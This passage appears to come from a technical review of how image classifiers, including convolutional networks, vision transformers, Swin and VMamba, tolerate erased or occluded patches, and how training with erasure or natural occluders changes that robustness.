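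In *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran the complementary test with heavy augmentation. They trained ViT-S and ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, both with the DeiT recipe, and also tried pre-training each network to reconstruct hidden patches. Augmentation made both networks much more robust to missing patches, and the pre-training helped even more. Li and colleagues still judged ViT-S more robust than ResNet-50, based on the shape of its curve.

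### Newer convolutional networks

ResNet-50, from 2015, differs from a transformer in many ways besides its use of convolution. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network that borrows its layout and training recipe from Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) repeated random PatchDrop on five pairs of ConvNeXt and Swin networks. In the smallest pair, each network has 28 million parameters and needs 4.5 billion operations per image, and the clean accuracies are 82.1 per cent for ConvNeXt and 81.2 per cent for Swin.

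The older convolutional networks in PatchDrop lost half of their accuracy with about 10 per cent of the patches missing, and nearly all of it by 40 per cent, but ConvNeXt kept a large part of its accuracy beyond 50 per cent. The early collapse is therefore a feature of older networks and their training. ConvNeXt was slightly behind Swin up to 50 per cent and much further behind after that. This gap at high levels is better evidence for an effect of architecture, because the ConvNeXt and Swin networks in each pair are so similar in other respects.

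*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) gives the actual accuracies for a wider set of networks. One is VMamba, a state-space model that reads the patches in sequence along four paths and carries a running summary from one patch to the next. T, S and B stand for tiny, small and base versions.

| Model | Intact | 50% erased, 16-pixel squares | 80% erased, 16-pixel squares | 50% erased, 8-pixel squares |
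| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 97.2% | 70.1% | 31.3% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8% | 88.8% | 57.7% | 58.1% |
| ViT-S | 96.1% | 85.1% | 41.7% | 25.9% |
| ViT-B | 97.5% | 89.2% | 50.1% | 40.0% |
| VMamba-B | 98.0% | 90.9% | 67.6% | 58.3% |
| Swin-T | 97.2% | 91.1% | 70.4% | 85.4% |
| Swin-B | 97.6% | 93.3% | 74.4% | 88.4% |

These accuracies are not comparable with those from PatchDrop. Malik and colleagues used 5,000 images, and clean accuracies near 97 per cent suggest that the images were unusually easy for these networks.

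With half of the image erased in 16-pixel squares, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B score almost the same, and with 80 per cent erased, ConvNeXt-B scores higher. The old gap between convolutional networks and plain vision transformers has disappeared for this pair. With half of the image erased, ConvNeXt-T is still 15 points behind ViT-S. But ConvNeXt-S scores 74.4 per cent, 14 points below ConvNeXt-B, so differences within a family can be about as large as differences between families.

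Swin-B scored higher than VMamba-B at every erasure level Malik and colleagues tested with 16-pixel squares, though only slightly at low levels, and VMamba-S did worse than ViT-S from 20 to 80 per cent erasure. These results don't quite support their conclusion that state-space models are the most robust overall and that Swin is better only under extreme loss.

Networks without attention can also have flat curves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, tested RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels up to 31 × 31. When patches were removed at random, it performed about as well as ViT and gradually overtook it at extreme levels. It was clearly better than ViT when the salient patches were removed first. BiT, a more typical convolutional network with similar pre-training, had deteriorated badly by 50 per cent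 removal.

This fits the earlier result that larger kernels helped a small network classify damaged digits. But RepLKNet and BiT were pre-trained in only broadly similar ways, so kernel size may not be the only relevant difference between them. A cleaner test would be to train one network several times with the same recipe, changing only the kernel size. ConvNeXt has larger kernels than ResNet-50, a different first layer and a newer training recipe, and changing these one at a time could show which of them prevents the collapse.

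### Masks that match the token grid

PatchDrop's squares coincide exactly with the tokens of most of the transformers it tested. With half of the patches erased, 98 of the 196 tokens are intact and 98 are completely blank. If the experimenter shifts the mask both down and sideways, each token overlaps four squares, and it stays intact with a probability of only

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

That leaves about 12 intact tokens, although the same share of the image is visible. A convolutional network like ResNet-50 has no token grid, so the alignment could favour the transformers.

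Naseer and colleagues checked whether alignment explained the gap by shifting the masks by a small offset, changing the size of the squares, and erasing single pixels. The transformers stayed ahead of ResNet-50 each time, so alignment can't account for the whole gap. It did have some effect, since the transformers did better when the squares were twice the width of a token, which keeps the edges aligned. With squares of 56 pixels, the gap shrank, probably because such large holes often hide everything useful.

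ViT-L was the exception, and its accuracy dropped markedly when the masks were offset. Naseer and colleagues note that it has over 300 million parameters and was trained without DeiT's heavy augmentation. Perhaps augmentation makes a transformer more robust to partly damaged tokens. But this can't be the full explanation, because ViT-L did better than the other models in the test that erased single pixels, which damages every token.

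A small offset is also a mild test, because most tokens remain either almost entirely visible or almost entirely blank. The 8-pixel squares in Malik and colleagues' experiment are a harsher test. Each 16-pixel token then consists of four squares, so again only about 6 per cent of tokens stay intact, but the typical token now has both visible and blank squares. ViT-B fell from 89.2 to 40.0 per cent when the squares changed from 16 to 8 pixels, a loss of 49 points. ConvNeXt-B lost 31 points and finished 18 points ahead of ViT-B. Smaller holes evidently hurt both networks, and the extra 18 points that ViT-B lost may be due to misalignment.

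Swin-T was barely affected, scoring 85.4 per cent, while ConvNeXt-T scored 23.9. Both networks begin by cutting the image into separate 4-pixel patches. The 8-pixel squares match this grid, so in both networks each patch starts either intact or blank. Alignment alone therefore can't explain the difference in scores, and later processing must matter. ConvNeXt's 7 × 7 kernels span 28 pixels of the image, so with 8-pixel holes nearly every output mixes visible and blank patches. Swin's attention can give the blank patches less weight.

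Swin's advantage seems to disappear when the holes are smaller than its tokens. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that VMamba was more robust than Swin to the removal of single pixels. Single-pixel holes leave almost no token intact, even though Swin's tokens are small. This agrees with the earlier finding that Swin fell behind people on patterns of squares 4 pixels wide or smaller.

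*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) reports a similar effect from shuffling patches instead of erasing them. A vision transformer with 16-pixel tokens scored 57.8 per cent on shuffled 32-pixel pieces, which align with its token grid, and 32.9 per cent on 24-pixel pieces, which don't. The smaller pieces also break up the object more, so misalignment doesn't explain the whole difference. A comparable convolutional network scored 9.2 per cent on the 24-pixel pieces.

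An experimenter can isolate the effect of alignment by keeping the hole size and erasure level fixed and shifting the mask by half a token in each direction. Any change in a transformer's accuracy would then come from alignment. A convolutional network without a patch grid could serve as a control.

### Occluders with content

ConvNeXt and Swin also differ on kinds of damage other than blank squares. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) replaced patches of each test image with patches from another image. ConvNeXt lost much more accuracy than Swin, and the gap widened as they replaced more patches. They attribute the difference to attention, which can discount patches that don't belong.

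Lee and colleagues then retrained both networks on images mixed in this way. Afterward, ConvNeXt performed about as well on the mixed images as the original Swin, while Swin's performance hardly changed. They conclude that the training gives convolutional networks an ability that transformers already have.

Their results on three other sets of occluded images are less clear-cut. The first set has objects pasted onto ImageNet pictures, the second has computer-generated kitchen scenes, and the third has photographs of household objects behind blocks or cardboard. For the second and third sets, the table gives the share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five.

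| Model | Pasted objects | Kitchen scenes | Real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.6% | 25.4% | 40.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, mixed patches | 48.9% | 26.1% | 42.6% |
| Swin-T | 56.5% | 18.4% | 41.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 49.4% | 21.9% | 48.4% |
| Swin-S | 60.4% | 20.5% | 44.3% |

Swin is 9 to 11 points ahead of ConvNeXt with pasted objects but behind it in the kitchen scenes, and neither network leads consistently on the photographs. Training ConvNeXt on mixed patches closed very little of the gap on pasted objects. The retrained network matched Swin only on the kind of damage it was trained on, which is a good reason to doubt that it had learned to ignore occluders in general.

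ConvNeXt recognises computer-generated objects better than Swin even without occlusion, which complicates the comparison in the kitchen scenes. Ruiz and colleagues, who created these scenes, therefore counted only the objects that a network had labelled correctly before the occluder appeared. Swin was slightly more robust on that measure, especially when the occluder stood directly in front of the object. The photographs show only about 40 objects with 12 occluded views each, so differences of a few points in the photograph results could be due to chance.

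One network's lead over another can therefore depend as much on the occluder as on the architecture, as it did in the comparison of CLIP models.

### Differences among recent transformers

How a transformer is trained can change its curve as much as switching to a different architecture. *Growing to See* (2026) compares large vision transformers that have the same final design, but some start with fewer layers and gain more during training. One group was pre-trained as masked autoencoders (MAE), which learn by reconstructing hidden patches. With half of the input masked, an MAE transformer grown by stacking layers kept about 75 per cent of its clean accuracy, while one trained at full depth from the start kept about 52 per cent. For DINOv3, a recent method that also needs no labels, growing the network made almost no difference to classification.

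*CODI* (2026) reports a similar effect of training. Its method for training transformers without labels improved their accuracy both when random patches were removed and when the patches that received the most attention were removed. For random patches, the improvement grew as more patches were removed.

*PoseBench* (2026) extends the comparison to real occlusion, but it tests whether a model's features can retrieve objects in the same pose, not whether the model can name them. Among ten families of vision transformers, DINOv2's score fell the least when less than a quarter of the object's surface was visible, while the scores of BEiT and an ordinary supervised transformer fell the most. DeiT III scored poorly at every level of visibility, from 0.53 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so its nearly constant score doesn't show that it handles occlusion well.

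These 2026 experiments include only transformers, so they can't show whether modern convolutional networks still lag behind. Meta's DINOv3 models could be used to test this, because they include ConvNeXt models and smaller transformers trained to imitate the same large transformer. An experimenter could run both types on identical masks, once aligned with the token grid and once shifted by half a token, then repeat the test with dropped tokens for the transformers and layer masking for the ConvNeXt models.

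## How training on erased images changes the curve

Training on damaged images usually flattens an erasure curve. DeiT had been trained on such images before it was tested with PatchDrop, and ResNet-50 became much more stable after similar training. A flatter curve is hard to interpret because the network may have learned to recognise objects from their parts, or it may only have learned to ignore one kind of blank.

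### Erasing and mixing

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, introduced one of the standard recipes. Each time a training image comes up, the software does the following:

1. With a probability of 0.5, leave the image alone and skip the other steps.
2. Draw the rectangle's area, between 2 and 40 per cent of the image.
3. Draw its ratio of height to width, between 0.3 and 3.33.
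4. Draw a position for its top left corner. If the rectangle would stick out of the image, go back to step 2.
5. Overwrite every pixel in the rectangle with a random value from 0 to 255.

Because of step 4, training erases less than the settings suggest. Large rectangles rarely fit, so those that do fit cover about 14 per cent of the image on average, although the midpoint of the range is 21 per cent. Half of the images stay intact, so the average training image loses only about 7 per cent of its pixels.

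Zhong and colleagues trained an 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with four different fills, five times each.

| Fill during training | Error on intact test images |
| --- | --- |
| No erasing | 5.17% |
| Random value for each pixel | 4.31% |
| ImageNet mean colour | 4.35% |
| Black | 4.62% |
| White | 4.85% |

Every fill lowered the error, and the gap between random values and the mean colour is well within the variation between runs. These errors were measured on intact images, so the table shows that erasing improves ordinary accuracy but doesn't measure robustness to occlusion. The shape of the erased area also mattered. When Zhong and colleagues replaced a random 10 per cent of individual pixels in half of the training images, the error rose to 6.13 per cent.

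They tested occlusion separately, by covering part of each test image with a rectangle of random values. With half of the image covered, the network trained with Random Erasing scored 43.6 per cent and the ordinary one scored 25.0. Training had erased at most 40 per cent of an image, so the benefit extended at least a little beyond the sizes the network was trained on.

Cutout, another method from 2017, erases a square of fixed size. CutMix and FMix instead fill the region with part of another image and mix the labels in proportion. If 30 per cent of a cat picture shows a truck, the correct label becomes 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent truck. A network trained with CutMix therefore has to recognise what is inside the rectangle, which Random Erasing trains it to ignore.

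### Learning to ignore the blank

The 2017 occlusion test used the same fill and range of shapes as the training. A network trained on thousands of noisy rectangles unrelated to the label may learn to ignore them. That would raise its accuracy on this test even if it had learned nothing about partly hidden objects, so the 19-point gain could come from either kind of learning.

Such habits can be quite specific. On CIFAR-10, for example, black rectangles biased CutMix networks far more than patterned ones did.

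The usual check is to change the fill, the shape or the erasure level between training and testing. Any gain that remains can't come from familiarity with the original blank. For datasets with object outlines, a more direct control would be to train a second network with blanks that cover only the background. It would learn to ignore the blanks but would never be trained on partly erased objects, so its curve would show how much ignoring the blanks helps on its own.

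### Changing the occluder between training and test

In *Occlusion-Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks via Inverted Cutout*, Körschens, Bodesheim and Denzler kept one square of each training image and erased everything else. The square is 16 to 128 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, so the method erases 67 to 99.5 per cent of the picture. They trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, this way and tested it on vehicles behind four kinds of occluder that were not used in training. The table gives results for one version of the network, with 60 to 80 per cent of the object hidden in all rows but the first.

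| Test occluder | Ordinary training | Inverted Cutout | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0 |
| White boxes | 66.3% | 97.9% | 31.6 points |
| Boxes of noise | 61.1% | 90.8% | 29.7 points |
| Textured boxes | 59.3% | 83.9% | 24.6 points |
| Pasted objects | 61.8% | 89.4% | 27.6 points |

This is good evidence that the network learned to use partial views. The gain for pasted objects is only 4 points smaller than the gain for white boxes. Both networks have the same clean accuracy, so a better starting point can't explain the gains. Accuracy also rose on photographs with natural occlusion, from 74.3 to 88.7 per cent at the heaviest level. That level has only 73 images, so the rise amounts to about ten more correct answers.

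Ordinary Cutout had a smaller effect on the same photographs, raising VGG-16's accuracy from 63.0 to 75.3 per cent, although those figures come from an earlier study whose networks had a different final stage. Körschens and colleagues suggest that Cutout leaves distant parts of the object visible together, so a network can learn to rely on seeing, say, both ends of a car, but a real occluder often hides one of them. A single small window shows only neighbouring parts, which are more likely to stay visible together.

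*Now You See Me* (2023) also reports that the type of occluder made little difference to convolutional networks. Training on occluded images helped more as the occluders got larger, which fits the success of a method that erases most of the picture.

However, transfer isn't guaranteed. For example, training ConvNeXt on mixed patches hardly helped it with pasted objects. ConvNeXt's standard training recipe already includes erasing and mixing, so the model may have had less to gain than VGG-16.

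### Training with natural occluders

A classifier meant to handle real occluders could be trained on images that contain them. Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects*, trained four copies of one convolutional network on ImageNet. They trained the first on clear images, the second on images with plain computer-generated shapes over the objects, the third with plain silhouettes of real objects, and the fourth with real objects that kept their textures.

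Coggan and Tong compared the networks with 30 people on images from eight categories. Nine types of black or white occluder left between 10 and 80 per cent of the picture visible, and people saw each image for a tenth of a second. All three networks trained on occluded images were more accurate than the one that was not. To measure how human-like each network was, Coggan and Tong correlated its accuracies across the occluder conditions with those of the participants. Training with natural silhouettes improved this correlation and training with natural textures improved it further, but training with artificial shapes did not improve it significantly.

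The correlation measures whether networks and people find the same occluders hard. It ignores overall accuracy, so a more human-like network isn't necessarily more robust. Coggan and Tong point out a different problem with the accuracies, which is that the similarity between each network's training occluders and the test occluders strongly predicted how well it did. Eight of the nine test occluders were computer-generated and all had a uniform colour, which should favour the network trained on artificial shapes.

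Their 2026 study, *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks*, added transformers and natural test occluders. Networks trained on geometric occluders remained vulnerable to natural occlusion and performed less like people than networks trained on natural occluders. Coggan and Tong infer that people become robust by learning to separate natural objects from one another, which takes more than practice with partial views.

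A network can improve a great deal and still be vulnerable, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the Inverted Cutout results, where plain erasure helped a lot against real occluders. The geometric shapes may also have hidden much less of the picture than Inverted Cutout does. And a network trained on natural occluders has an advantage when tested on them, just as Random Erasing had with noisy rectangles. The fairest test would use occluders unlike those in either training set.

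In *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (December 2026) avoid the problem by leaving occluders out of the test. They trained models to control a two-armed robot from camera images, keeping the architecture, demonstrations and training budget fixed and changing only how they damaged the training images. Then they tested the models in simulation on undamaged images with unfamiliar tables and walls.

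| Damage to training images | Success, unfamiliar background |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.6% |
| Random Erasing, solid colour | 27.4% |
| Varied shapes, plain colour on the natural ones | 50.6% |
| Varied shapes, natural textures kept | 53.4% |

The varied shapes came from Coggan and Tong's set of occluders, half of them cut from photographs and half artificial. No test image contained a blank, so learning to ignore blanks can't explain the gains. Shape mattered much more than texture, and on a second benchmark plain shapes did slightly better than textured ones. The gains on that benchmark were smaller, probably because its training images already had varied backgrounds. Ding and colleagues trained each model only once. They also measured tolerance of new backgrounds, so a classifier's erasure curve might not change in the same way.

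### Matching the model to the amount of occlusion

Training also adapts a network to a particular amount of erasure. Gijzen and colleagues based their method, OASIC (occlusion-agnostic and severity-informed classification), on this. They fine-tuned separate copies of DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels, to distinguish the 196 types of car. Each copy had a limit on how much of each training image could be covered, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. For the copy with a limit of 40 per cent, grey blobs covered a random share of each image between 0 and 40 per cent.

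Copies tended to do best, relative to the others, on test images with about as much occlusion as their own limit. Their advantage shrank as the test level moved away from it, so no single copy was best everywhere. OASIC therefore chooses a copy for each test image:

1. **Find the occluder.** A program called AnomalyDINO compares each patch of the image with patches from clean photographs, one photograph per type of car. Patches unlike any of these get a high score. Smoothing the scores gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1.
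2. **Paint it grey.** Otsu's method picks a threshold that splits the pixels into two groups, and every pixel above the threshold becomes mid-grey.
3. **Estimate the severity.** The average score over the whole image serves as an estimate of the share that is covered.
4. **Choose the model.** The copy whose limit is closest to this estimate labels the grey-masked image.

In step 2, the best threshold is the one that maximises

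ω₀ω₁(μ₀ − μ₁)²

where ω₀ and ω₁ are the shares of pixels in the two groups and μ₀ and μ₁ are their mean scores. This favours two sizeable groups with very different scores.

OASIC raised the area under the accuracy curve by 23.7 points over a model fine-tuned on clear cars, and by 18.5 over one trained on cars behind vegetation. These comparisons don't show which part of the method produced the gains, because both baselines lack both the grey masking and the choice of model.

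An earlier version of the work, on 29 types of tank, includes the missing comparison. Gijzen and colleagues tested with vegetation, smoke and rubble, then averaged the results.

| Method | Area under the curve | Highest accuracy at any level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OASIC | 42.6 | 76.1% |
| Grey masking, one model trained on 0–90% | 41.8 | 68.1% |
| Trained on vegetation, no masking | 36.2 | 63.3% |
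| Trained on clear images, no masking | 25.9 | 70.2% |

One broadly trained model with grey masking achieved 15.8 of OASIC's 16.7-point gain over clean training. Choosing among models added only 0.8 points of area, well within the margin of error of more than 4. Choosing helped mostly below 40 per cent occlusion, where the broadly trained model did somewhat worse. The test set had only 41 pictures, so this is a rough guide, but someone who mainly expects heavy occlusion would probably need only one model.

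The tank study also tested transfer between occluders. The next table gives areas under the curve.

| Test occluder | Trained on clear images | Trained on vegetation | Gain | Trained on grey, with masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vegetation | 25.89 | 39.19 | 13.30 | 39.47 |
| Smoke | 28.04 | 35.46 | 7.42 | 43.69 |
| Rubble | 23.88 | 34.03 | 10.15 | 39.24 |

Training on vegetation helped most against vegetation, but 56 per cent of that gain carried over to smoke and 76 per cent to rubble. By this estimate, learning what leaves look like accounts for between a quarter and a half of the improvement. The grey-trained models showed no such advantage against vegetation, because the masking turns every occluder into something close to the grey used in their training. Gijzen and colleagues tested each erasure level with a model trained at exactly that level, which helped both kinds of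 training and means that each curve combines several models.

The severity estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. The average score was too high for lightly covered tanks and too low for heavily covered ones, yet it worked almost as well as a nearly perfect estimate. When the estimate was off, models trained on a range of levels lost less accuracy than models trained at one fixed level.

Finding the occluder is a more serious weakness. In the car study, AnomalyDINO could hardly tell the rubble from the car once rubble covered most of the image. It scored a random rubble pixel higher than a random visible pixel 94 per cent of the time with a fifth of the image covered, but only 58 per cent of the time with four fifths covered. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

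Chandler and Mingolla had already tried treating the occluder separately in 2016. They found that training a convolutional network on occluded images made its accuracy fall more slowly as occlusion increased, but the network was still inaccurate under heavy occlusion. When they added stages that located the occluders and painted over them with plausible content, the network did nearly as well with more than 81 per cent of the pixels occluded as with none.

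### Masked autoencoders

Masked autoencoders train on incomplete images before they train on labels. During pre-training, the network receives a random quarter of the patches, 49 out of 196, and a second network learns to reconstruct the rest. Fine-tuning then trains the first network to classify.

In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) removed the patches that a fine-tuned network of this kind attended to most. They ranked the patches with attention rollout, which estimates each patch's contribution to the output by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. Accuracy stayed high with half of the patches removed and fell steeply when more than 60 per cent were removed. It was still 60.8 per cent with 90 per cent of the patches removed, which leaves about 20.

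They conclude that the network can classify from whichever patches remain. They also find that its attention spans long distances from the first layer on, perhaps because reconstructing a mostly hidden picture requires combining distant patches.

However, the 60.8 per cent comes from a test on 500 images from ten ImageNet classes, and Shrivastava and colleagues report no result for an ordinary vision transformer under the same masks to compare it with. They also don't say what replaced the removed patches. This matters because pre-training leaves hidden patches out of the input entirely, so the network would be used to missing tokens but not to black squares.

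The ranking is another source of uncertainty. High accuracy after removing the "most attended" patches could mean that the network is robust, or that attention rollout is a poor guide to which patches matter. Removing the same number of patches at random would help distinguish these explanations. If random removal reduced accuracy about as much, the top-ranked patches would not be the important ones.

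### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two training regimes are comparable only if the networks share an architecture, starting weights and original photographs. Zhong and colleagues kept these the same when they tested Random Erasing. Training length should also match, including any pre-training, which makes it hard to compare a masked autoencoder with a transformer that had only labelled training. Even equal training lengths can favour one network, because one trained with a different hole in each picture may keep improving after one trained on clear pictures has stopped. Measuring the curves at several points in training would show this.

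Clean accuracy is harder to hold fixed, because the training changes it. Inverted Cutout happened to leave it unchanged in the vehicle test. In other cases, the experimenter can save each network at several stages of training and compare two versions, one from each network, with equal clean accuracy. If no such pair exists, comparing the full accuracy curves is safer than comparing NAUC, because the fine-tuned CLIP model's gain on clear images lowered its NAUC.

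Separating familiarity with the test occluder from a more general ability to recognize hidden objects requires a crossed design. The experimenter trains one network with occluder A and another with occluder B, at the same erasure levels, and tests both on A, B and a third occluder that neither has seen. If each network is more accurate than the other only on its own training occluder, the difference between them is due to familiarity. If one is also more accurate on the third, it has learned something more general about hidden objects.
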